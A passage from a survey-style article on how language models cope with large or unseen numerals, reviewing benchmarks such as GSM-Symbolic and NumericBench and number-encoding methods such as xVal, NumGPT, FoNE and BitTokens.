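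The strongest models tested had little trouble with the logic. GPT-4o's logical errors hardly changed as the numbers grew, and o3-mini, a model that reasons at length before answering, made almost no errors that depended on number size. o3-mini did use more tokens, rising from an average of 288 at level 1 to 580 at level 6, partly because the numbers are longer. Its figures are rough because it answered only 100 problems per level. Implausible quantities, such as three million dance classes taught in a day, didn't derail either model, so if such numbers harm reasoning, they mainly harm weaker models.

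Shrestha and colleagues also report that models do arithmetic better when a calculation stands alone than when it is part of a word problem. They tested this by collecting calculations that the models got wrong in word problems and asking for them again separately. Since the models had failed on all of these, their scores could only stay the same or improve. A fair test would also repeat the calculations that the models got right.

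### Changing numbers without making them larger

GSM-Ranges changes the size of numbers, whereas *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) keeps it about the same. *GSM-Symbolic* turns 100 GSM8K problems into templates and fills each one 50 times with new names and numbers. Because the new numbers stay close to the original range, the result concerns changed numerals and has little to do with numerals unseen in training.

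Most of the 25 models did worse on new versions of the 100 problems with different names and numbers. Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 fell from 42% on the originals to 30.5%, and Phi-3.5 mini fell from 88% to 82.1%. GPT-4o stayed at about 95%. Changing only the names made less difference than changing the numbers. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that models imitate the reasoning in their training data and don't reason formally.

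The paper also mentions a simpler explanation: some models had probably seen the original GSM8K problems during training. A model that remembers a problem may still recognise it when a name changes from Sophie to Anna, but the remembered answer is wrong once the numbers change. If so, the original scores were too high, and the drop in scores doesn't show how the model handles the new numbers.

Harder arithmetic probably explains a small part of the fall in accuracy. Mirzadeh and colleagues checked the equations that the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B wrote in its answers, and 98.9% were right on GSM8K and 98.3% on the new versions. If an answer contains four equations and one mistake spoils it, this difference would lower accuracy by about 2 points, but the model's score fell by 8 points.

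It is also unclear how much of the fall is real. A model that gets 80% of such problems right in the long run would score between about 72% and 88% on most sets of 100 by chance alone. *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov, 2025) argues that the original paper used the wrong statistical test because it ignored this uncertainty. In a revised version, Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results are not significant under the critics' assumptions, but they reject those assumptions because they think a system that understood a problem would solve every version of it. The re-examination of GSM-Symbolic that introduced the "large-number effect" tested 20 open models, allowing for differences in difficulty between problems, and found a significant change in only eight with the original prompt. It also found that the new problems contain larger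 integers on average, so some real declines could come from number size.

The effect may be stronger outside English. MGSM-Pro applies the same method to problems in nine languages. Changing the digits caused large drops in performance in many languages with little training text, according to its summary on Kosei Uemura's page at Mila, a research institute in Quebec. The training data probably contains far fewer worked problems in those languages, so models get less practice applying a method to new numbers.

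### What the 2026 scores can and can't show

Ni ran GSM-Symbolic on newer models for the 2026 survey. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the main version and on a harder version that adds one condition to each problem.

| Model | Main version | One extra condition |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 96.8 | 94.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75.7 | 85.5 |
| Gemini 3, minimal reasoning | 26.4 | 10.5 |
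| Gemini 3, high reasoning | 78.2 | 56.3 |

Only the figures for GPT-5.4 look reliable. In the original paper, GPT-4o got 94.9% on the main version in 2024, and even small models such as Phi-3.5 mini passed 80%. Gemini 3 is unlikely to be worse at school maths than a model with a few billion parameters, and Claude Opus 4.6 is unlikely to do better on problems with an extra condition. Ni's other results also make weak arithmetic an unlikely explanation, since the minimal version of Gemini 3 got the highest score of the four on short numerals in Number Cookbook. A fault in the prompts or in how the test extracted answers is more likely. The table also has no scores on the original GSM8K problems, so it can't show whether changing the numbers made any difference.

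Ni also describes GSM-Ranges as a way to train models on larger numbers. Shrestha and colleagues used it only to test models. They suggest that training on a wider range of numbers might help, but their paper contains no training experiment.

### Tables of prices and weather readings

A financial or scientific table can contain thousands of numbers, far more than the handful in a word problem. *Exposing Numeracy Gaps* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced NumericBench, a test that includes weather records and share prices from a Chinese financial website. The model must find a value, such as the first date on which a share closed at 61.76 yuan, compare values, or summarise them, for instance by counting the days on which the price rose. Each question has eight possible answers, so guessing scores 12.5%. The three students who took the test answered all of these questions correctly.

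| Task | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a value, share prices | 37.5 | 47.5 | 26.8 |
| Find a value, weather | 15.4 | 10.9 | 19.8 |
| Compare values, share prices | 33.0 | 22.5 | 14.8 |
| Compare values, weather | 64.2 | 35.8 | 29.8 |
| Summarise, share prices | 17.4 | 13.0 | 17.0 |
| Summarise, weather | 16.5 | 15.1 | 16.1 |

Li and colleagues attribute these scores partly to models treating numbers as separate tokens with no continuous size. But the numerals are ordinary. A price of 9.79 yuan or a temperature of 26.25 degrees is neither long nor far outside the usual range, and a model that splits numerals into digits or three-digit groups was trained on every piece. The tables, however, average more than 27,000 tokens. To find the first date a price reached a certain level, a model must check row after row and keep track of the earliest match. If it answers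 directly, it must do this without writing out intermediate steps.

Other results from the same paper also suggest that length and clutter cause errors. Accuracy was generally lower on longer tables, and it fell for most models when Li and colleagues added up to six irrelevant columns. They didn't test the effect of keeping a table the same length and replacing its prices with rarer or larger ones, so NumericBench can't show whether unfamiliar numbers cause any of the errors.

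In another test, models counted the numbers in a string of letters and digits, such as the three in "effV2x98o7Lo". GPT-4o was right 18.2% of the time on strings of 50 characters and 4.2% on strings of 200. Digits such as 2 and 7 are very common in training data, so the difficulty must lie in separating and counting the numbers. The tokenizer may make this worse by joining or splitting characters in ways that hide where a number begins.

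When Ni ran part of NumericBench in 2026, GPT-5.4 scored 98.3% on questions about number lists. The best of the original models scored less than 50% on comparable questions, though the versions of the test may differ. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 33.9%, which again looks more like a problem with the test than a real gap between two leading models. The arithmetic results were more consistent. Each of the four models scored about the same, within about 2 points, on questions written with symbols, such as a + b, as on the same questions in words, such as "a plus b". But replacing symbols with words changes the context much less than asking about a dance teacher's weekly income does.

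### Mistakes that matter in finance and medicine

Some of the most serious mistakes would be simple, such as a misplaced decimal point in a dose or an extra digit in a company's revenue. Ni's survey reports that models have failed at comparing doses and have put false figures into financial summaries, but it gives no source or error rate for either claim.

Most of the measured evidence from these fields is about predicting numbers, as in Spithourakis and Riedel's work on hospital records, or searching for them, as in the study of financial text search. Neither study tested whether a current model misreads a number in its input.

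GSM-Ranges comes closest to testing this, because its grading also counted copying errors. For example, a model might rewrite 1,337,042 as 13,337,042, which is about ten times too large. Shrestha and colleagues examined 100 answers from each of nine models in each of the three largest number ranges. They found no copying errors with numbers between 10,000 and 100,000. With numbers between 1 million and 10 million, Qwen 2.5 7B made four, three other small models made one each, and the other five, including GPT-4o, made none. These rates are low, but a copying error is harder to notice than a wrong method because every later step can be correct.

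## Which changes to a model or its training help with unseen numerals?

Researchers have tried to help models with unfamiliar numerals by changing how the numeral is written, the vector that represents it, the way the model predicts numbers, or the numbers in the training data. They have mostly tested the first three on small models trained from scratch, so it is less clear how well those methods would work in a large commercial model.

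### Spelling numerals in regular pieces

If a model has one token per digit, ten thoroughly trained embeddings are enough to spell any whole number, but numbers take up more tokens. Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, trained versions of a 117-million-parameter model that represented numbers differently. The numbers ran from 10⁻¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ and had up to 15 significant digits, so many of the test numerals were almost certainly new to the model, though numbers of that size were not. The version with single-digit tokens got more than twice as many multiplications right as the one with tokens of up to three digits, but it needed 49 tokens for an average addition problem, compared with 31.

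Scientific notation makes a number's size explicit. If a model reads 7,431 as 7.431 × 10³, it sees the same exponent as in every other number in the thousands. *xVal* (Golkar, Pettee and colleagues, 2023) compared four ways of splitting this notation into tokens, each with three significant digits. The smallest vocabulary has 28 tokens and uses five of them for −60.2: a minus sign, 6, 0, 2 and an exponent. The largest has 28,800 tokens, one for every combination of sign, digits and exponent, so every number takes a single token, but the token for any value missing from the training data is untrained.

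Separate tokens for digits and exponent can cause a different error. Golkar and colleagues trained models to predict temperatures, rescaled to small numbers around zero. When the right answer was close to 1, models with separate tokens often predicted 0.1. In this notation, 1 is 100 × 10⁻² and 0.1 is 100 × 10⁻³. The most common digits were 100 and the most common exponent was −3, so the models combined them, even though 100 × 10⁻³ was much rarer than 100 × 10⁻². The version with one token per value did not make this mistake.

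NumeroLogic, a method from 2024, writes the number of digits in front of each numeral, so that a model reading from the left can tell whether the first digit stands for thousands or millions. The E-digit spelling, which helped GenBERT with enlarged numbers, has a similar purpose. When Dutulescu and colleagues retested NumeroLogic on a GPT-2 model trained from scratch, accuracy on multiplication rose from 24.5% to 54.5%. But accuracy on whole-number division fell from 73.9% to 0.6%, and the average over all tasks fell from 68.7% to 63.3%.

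### Averaging the vectors of familiar numbers

Jiang and colleagues gave every numeral a vector by blending the vectors of a few hundred typical numbers, which they called prototypes. They chose the prototypes by grouping the numerals in the training text, then calculated the vector for a number n as a weighted average:

e(n) = Σ w(p) e(p)

Here e(p) is the learned vector of prototype p. In one version of the method, the weight w(p) is proportional to 1 / |ln p − ln n|, so the prototypes closest to n on a logarithmic scale get the largest weights.

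Suppose the numeral 7,431 never occurred in training, and there are only two prototypes, 2,000.06 and 10,372.49. Both are among those that the method found in Wikipedia. The natural logarithm of 7,431 is 8.913, and those of the prototypes are 7.601 and 9.247, so the distances are 1.312 and 0.333. Their inverses are 0.76 and 3.00, and scaling these to add up to 1 gives

e(7,431) = 0.20 e(2,000.06) + 0.80 e(10,372.49).

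For 7,432, the prototype weights change by less than a hundredth of a percentage point, so the two numerals get almost the same vector. The usual training on contexts can't guarantee this for rare numerals. Every numeral in the training text also helps train the prototypes, so an unseen numeral benefits from the numerals seen in training. The full model spreads the weight over 200 or more prototypes.

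The example also shows a problem with numbers far above the largest prototype. At a trillion, both prototypes are so far away that their distances are nearly equal, and the weights become 48% and 52%. A number near 4,700 has the same weights, so the model couldn't distinguish the two. Jiang and colleagues' prototypes extend much higher than 10,372, but numbers far enough above their largest prototype would have the same problem.

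With prototype embeddings, the number closest in value also had the closest vector in 68% of the magnitude tests, compared with 12% for ordinary skip-gram embeddings. Prototypes also helped a model label heights and weights in messages to an online clothing shop. When Jiang and colleagues replaced heights such as 177 with 176 or 178, a model trained on little data dropped from 75.8 to 71.7 F1 with ordinary embeddings, but only from 78.5 to 76.9 with prototypes. Training the prototype embeddings was 40–45% slower.

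A control experiment suggests that storing a numeral's value in its vector is not enough. Jiang and colleagues gave each numeral a fixed vector with the logarithm of its value in one entry. The nearest number had the closest vector 84% of the time, the best result. But in the test with numerals removed from Wikipedia sentences, the right numeral ranked 686th on average with the fixed vectors, no better than guessing. It ranked 344th with the better version of the prototypes, slightly ahead of the vectors built from digits. A model has to learn which values go with which words, and fixed vectors limited its ability to learn this.

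The average is also the same whether a numeral is a year or a quantity. The words closest to the prototype near 2,000 include "millennium" and "internet", so averaging gives 7,431 a little of the meaning of a year. Jiang and colleagues suggest giving a numeral such as 2019 one vector for the year and another for the quantity, but they did not test this.

### A separate vector for the exponent

*NumGPT* (Jin, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) splits each number into a mantissa, which holds the digits, and an exponent, which gives the size. For 7,431, these are 7.431 and 3. The model learns one vector for each exponent from −8 to 12, so 7,431 uses a vector that is trained on all the numbers in the thousands.

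A formula supplies the vector for the mantissa. It compares the mantissa f with 48 reference points q, evenly spaced from −10 to 10, and fills one entry of the vector for each:

entry = exp(−(f − q)² / 0.25).

For 7.431, the entry for the reference point at 7.45 is 0.999. The entries for the neighbouring points at 7.02 and 7.87 are 0.51 and 0.46, and entries for points farther away are close to zero. The formula needs no training, so it works for any mantissa. However, numbers with an exponent above 12 all share a single "overflow" vector. There is also a jump at each power of ten, because 9,999 has the mantissa 9.999 and the exponent 3, while 10,000 has the mantissa 1 and the exponent 4.

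Jin and colleagues tested NumGPT against an ordinary GPT model of the same size. In one task, the models judged answers to questions such as how many grams two eggs weigh, where anything from 70 to 140 counted as right. When trained from scratch, NumGPT got 97.2% right and GPT got 79.0%. On word problems with addition and subtraction, NumGPT correctly judged 88.1% of proposed answers, while GPT was at chance. Both models got about 95% right when comparing numbers.

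These results come from judging proposed answers. When the models had to write the answers themselves, for sums with totals above 10,000, NumGPT's typical error was about 7% and GPT's about 25%. NumGPT's answers were closer, but they were still typically wrong.

### Scaling a single vector

xVal, the method of Golkar and colleagues, replaces every number in the text with the same special token and multiplies that token's vector by the number's value. A temperature of −2.6 becomes −2.6 times the vector, so the model needs no further training to represent a value it has never seen. When it predicts a number, a separate output layer gives the value directly instead of choosing tokens.

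Golkar and colleagues trained small models of 43.5 million parameters on temperature records and simulated planetary orbits. xVal predicted temperatures slightly better than the best of the four spellings and took 9 hours to train instead of 19. The orbit simulations in the training data had time steps of only 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 or 0.8, and the models then had to infer time steps in between. All the spelled models except the single-digit one predicted only those four values. xVal's predictions changed smoothly between them, and its mean squared error was about a quarter of that of the best spelled version. On the four familiar values, one spelled version made no errors, while xVal made small ones.

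The method works only for numbers in a narrow range, because the normalisation layers in transformers rescale vectors to a standard length, which largely cancels the effect of multiplying by a large number. Users therefore have to rescale their data to between −5 and 5, and a dataset with measurements of both atoms and galaxies does not fit well into that range.

xVal's output layer gives only one value, so it can't represent two very different answers as both plausible. Golkar and colleagues suspect this is why xVal did badly at inferring a planet's mass, which is highly uncertain. Its squared error was 1.33, compared with 0.33 for the better versions that spelled numbers out.

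### Encoding numbers as waves or bits

The waves in pretrained embeddings suggest another way to compute a numeral's vector. FoNE, a method by Zhou, Fu and colleagues, represents a number by the sine and cosine of its position in cycles of length 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. It adds these values to a learned vector that marks the token as a number. A formula gives the values for any number, so a new numeral has a precise code if it is below the longest period.

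Addition is simple in this code because the model can add numbers by adding their angles. For 347 + 226, the hand with period 10 is at 252° for the 7 and at 216° for the 6. These add to 468°, which is one full turn plus 108°, the position of 3, the last digit of 573. The hand with period 100 gives the last two digits, 73, in the same way, so the model does not need to carry.

Multiplication has no such shortcut. Kreitner and colleagues proved that a network which multiplies numbers in this code has to convert the angles into digits, multiply and carry, and convert the result back into angles. Taking logarithms first would make multiplication easy, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, but it would make addition hard. They tried to build a model that could switch between the two codes and failed.

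Their own method, BitTokens, represents a number with the 64 bits computers use to store it, which encode the sign, the power of two and the digits. Each bit becomes one entry of the number's vector. They also added the bits of the number's reciprocal, which helps with division. A new number is then a new combination of entries the model has already trained on in other numbers. The table gives the percentage of exactly right answers in their comparison, in which each model learned several number tasks and ordinary text together.

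| Representation | Tokens per addition problem | Addition | Multiplication | Division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens of up to three digits | 31 | 92.6 | 29.0 | 37.9 |
| Single digits | 49 | 96.2 | 78.4 | 51.4 |
| xVal | 8 | 0.2 | 3.0 | 1.3 |
| FoNE | 8 | 76.7 | 16.4 | 13.6 |
| BitTokens | 8 | 97.7 | 97.8 | 98.2 |

FoNE did much better at addition than at multiplication, as expected from the argument about angles. The result for xVal is less informative, because Kreitner and colleagues had to fit 29 orders of magnitude on either side of zero into its narrow range. They were also testing rivals to their own method. All the test numbers came from the same range as the training numbers, so the table doesn't show how any of the methods would do with larger ones.

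A model that writes a number as a single token also has to produce the whole answer at once. Finding the mean of a list requires adding and then dividing, and a model that writes digits can do some of this work at each digit. When Kreitner and colleagues trained models on this task alone, those using single-digit tokens got about 97% of the leading digits right, and those using BitTokens got 53%.

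### Keeping the digits and adding the value

A model can also keep the ordinary tokens and receive each numeral's value as extra information. Dutulescu and colleagues insert a special token before each numeral, and a small network computes this token's vector from the number's digits, sign and length. The digits stay in the text, so the model can still copy them exactly.

This is harder when the model writes a number, because the extra token comes before the number, whose value isn't known yet. The model has to estimate the vector from its internal state, so Dutulescu and colleagues trained it on every example twice, once with the true vector and once with the estimate. This doubled the computation needed for training.

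On a test covering most of the Number Cookbook tasks, with numerals of up to seven digits, a GPT-2 model that read numerals one digit at a time got 72.4% right with the extra token and 68.7% without it. Division with decimal or fractional answers improved most, from 46.4% to 64.6%, and multiplication rose from 24.5% to 36.7%. Finding the remainder after division stayed very poor, at 5.1% compared with 7.6%. The training examples also had up to seven digits, so the experiment doesn't show whether the method helps with longer numerals.

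Other papers connect similar encoders to language models. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) encodes a number using waves with periods of up to 10¹², a vector for its logarithm and another for its sign. The logarithm distinguishes numbers such as 5 and 1,000,000,000,005, which have the same angle on every wave. One version replaces the numeral's token with this encoding, and the other adds the encoding to the ordinary text tokens. In a system for recommending products, *Tokenizing Numerical and Embedding Features for LLM RecSys* (2026) turns the prices of items a user has clicked on into waves and compresses them into a few extra input vectors.

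### Predicting a value instead of a string

All these methods except the spellings change how a model reads numbers. In 2018, Spithourakis and Riedel changed how a model predicts them. Ordinary training penalises 1998 and 3 equally when the right answer is 1999. Their model instead predicts a probability curve over the number line, made up of 256 bell curves with fixed centres and widths. The context determines only the weight of each bell curve.

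A curve gives any exact value a probability of zero, so the model also predicts how many decimal places the numeral has. The probability of the numeral 74.5 is then

P("74.5") = P(one decimal place) × (area under the curve from 74.45 to 74.55).

The model gives unseen numerals a probability in the same way as familiar ones, and a prediction close to the correct number now gets a lower loss than a distant one. If the model puts all its weight on a bell curve centred on 1998 with a standard deviation of 2, the area between 1998.5 and 1999.5 is 0.17, so 1999 is still fairly likely. If the curve were centred on 3, that area would be practically zero and the loss on 1999 would be very large.

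Spithourakis and Riedel tested this on records from a London chest hospital and on paragraphs from scientific papers. The table gives the error of the most likely numeral as a percentage of the true value.

| Model | Hospital records: mean error | Hospital records: median error | Scientific papers: mean error | Scientific papers: median error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the median value | 426 | 52 | 8,039 | 99 |
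| Softmax over a fixed vocabulary | 622 | 22 | 1,947 | 81 |
| Digit by digit | 514 | 18 | 1,287 | 52 |
| Probability curve | 348 | 14 | 590 | 90 |

On the hospital records, the curve's mean error was 18% lower than that of the constant guess, the next best model. On the scientific papers, it was 54% lower than the digit-by-digit model's. But the curve's median error there was much higher than that model's, so the curve mainly prevented extreme mistakes.

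This is probably because many numerals in scientific papers are not quantities. The 6334 in NGC 6334, the name of an astronomical object, is a catalogue number, so predicting a nearby value is no better than predicting a distant one. Spithourakis and Riedel also combined the methods in a model that selects one for each numeral. It mostly used memorised tokens for years and common drug doses, digits for two-digit measurements, and the curve for values such as a stroke volume of 74.5 ml. This model had the lowest perplexity on numerals in the hospital records, but it did not reduce the errors in the table.

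A 2025 method, *Regress, Don't Guess*, keeps ordinary tokens but adds a training penalty that grows with the distance between the predicted and true numbers. Dutulescu and colleagues report that it fits into existing training pipelines and improves arithmetic accuracy.

### Exact digits or smooth size

A smooth code gives 7,431 and 7,432 almost the same vector, so whatever the model learns about one applies to the other. But arithmetic and copying require the model to tell the two apart, which is hard if their vectors are nearly equal. Golkar and colleagues measured this conflict by training models to look up numbers in a short list. The numbers lay between −3 and 3, but the training data contained none between 0.3 and 0.5. Their experiment is one of the few with numerals known to be absent from all of a model's training data.

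| Encoding | Exactly right, familiar range | Exactly right, missing range | Typical error, familiar range | Typical error, missing range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single digits and an exponent | 91% | 65.7% | 0.14 | 0.62 |
| One token per value | 99.9% | 34.5% | 0.08 | 0.30 |
| xVal | 6% | 1.5% | 0.05 | 0.06 |

An answer counted as exactly right if all three significant digits matched, and the typical error is the root-mean-square error. Encoding each value as one token was nearly perfect on familiar numbers but lost two-thirds of its accuracy on the missing ones, whose tokens never occurred in training. Encoding numbers as single digits kept most of its accuracy, because the digits were familiar even though the numerals were new. xVal's errors were small in both ranges, but it almost never reproduced a number exactly.

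Jin and colleagues saw the same conflict with the method of Sundararaman and colleagues, which turns a number's value into an angle. Probes could accurately decode numbers from these vectors, but a GPT model that used them compared numbers correctly 75% of the time, compared with 95% for one that used ordinary tokens. Jin and colleagues suspect that the vectors of nearby numbers were too similar for the model to separate.

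BitTokens are at the other extreme. In binary, 7 is 0111 and 8 is 1000, so all four digits change from one number to the next. If the right answer is 7, training penalises a prediction of 8 more heavily than a prediction of 3 (0011). The model still learned arithmetic well, so calculation doesn't require a smooth code. Waves offer a compromise, because the slow ones change smoothly with the number's size and the fast ones identify its digits. But FoNE's poor multiplication results show that a code can be unique and partly smooth and still work badly for a particular operation.

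Giving every number a valid vector therefore solves only the first part of the problem. The layers that use the vector were trained on a limited range of numbers and can still extrapolate badly beyond it. Even a model that represents both operands perfectly can lack a method for the calculation, as the near-zero scores for remainders suggest.

### Training on more and more varied numbers

The most direct remedy is to train the model on the numbers it will have to process. This helped NAQANet with enlarged numbers in DROP, but GenBERT's arithmetic failed just above the range of its training examples, so developers have to choose the range in advance.

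Pretraining on more ordinary text may not help. Jin and colleagues pretrained a standard GPT model on 2.5 billion words of Wikipedia before training it to judge quantities such as the weight of eggs. It got 72.0% right, compared with 79.0% without the pretraining. They suspect that Wikipedia contains too few calculations to teach arithmetic.

The order of the examples can matter as much as the encoding. Kreitner and colleagues started with easy problems and moved on to harder ones as the model improved. Without this schedule, the share of leading digits the model got right in multiplication fell from 99% to 39% with BitTokens and from 89% to 48% with single-digit encoding. So part of BitTokens' advantage in their comparison depends on the schedule.

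Practice with numbers also leaves less training for language. Kreitner and colleagues created 30 million examples for each task and gave every model the same total of 10 billion tokens. The single-digit model had a perplexity of 30 on web text when it trained on text alone and 64 when it also learned the number tasks. For BitTokens, their method, the figures were 28 and 49. BitTokens had the lowest perplexity of the five models, but number practice still made it worse at predicting text, which weakens their conclusion that the method doesn't harm language understanding. Larger models with far more training data could probably learn the number tasks with less harm to language.

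### What developers can add to a pretrained model

Some remedies work on a finished model, while others require developers to train most of it again.

| Remedy | What needs training | Tests so far |
|---|---|---|
| Commas that group digits from the right | Nothing | Improved addition in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 |
| E-digit spelling | The existing model, on a new task | Helped GenBERT with enlarged numbers |
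| Fine-tuning on varied numbers | The existing model | Helped small open models on questions like those in training |
| Extra token computed from the value | A small encoder and the existing model | Only on a model trained from scratch |
| New digit tokens | New embeddings and, in practice, the whole model | Mostly on small models trained from scratch |
| xVal, FoNE or BitTokens | An encoder, a new output layer and, in practice, the whole model | Only on small models trained from scratch |

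Replacing a pretrained model's embeddings is risky because its later layers have adapted to them. The old embeddings are also useful. Zhou and colleagues found that models trained from scratch on addition were less accurate than pretrained ones, but that giving them only a pretrained model's number embeddings made them equally accurate. Repairing a few bad embeddings is safer. When Kadlčík and colleagues adjusted four embeddings in Llama 3 1B to fit the pattern of the rest, the model made fewer addition errors.

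Placing the value alongside existing tokens looks like the easiest of the new encodings to add to a pretrained model, because the old tokens keep working if the model learns to ignore the new one. Dutulescu and colleagues designed their method for this but leave tests on large pretrained models to future work. They also describe OccamLLM, a 2024 system that connects a language model's internal activations to a module that does exact arithmetic. This avoids the representation problem without changing the language model.

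Single-token methods also have practical problems. Software has to find the numbers in a text and decide which are quantities. Kreitner and colleagues list scientific notation, the right number of decimal places and the formatting of answers as unsolved. A code based only on value gives 2.5 and 2.50 the same vector, although the second implies a more precise measurement. Kreitner and colleagues also don't know whether a large model with BitTokens could still remember facts that contain numbers.

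Released models use the simpler remedies, usually splitting numbers into single digits or having a token for every number of up to three digits. Dutulescu and colleagues list Qwen among the single-digit models, while Kreitner and colleagues list it among those with longer tokens. Dutulescu and colleagues are probably right, since they cite Qwen's own technical report. As far as is publicly known, no leading general-purpose model computes its number embeddings from the numbers' values. Developers have less reason to try this now that their models can write out the steps of a calculation or run code, but both methods take time. In Kreitner and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 with its reasoning set to maximum averaged about 8,700 tokens per multiplication, while the small BitTokens model needed eight, including the question.
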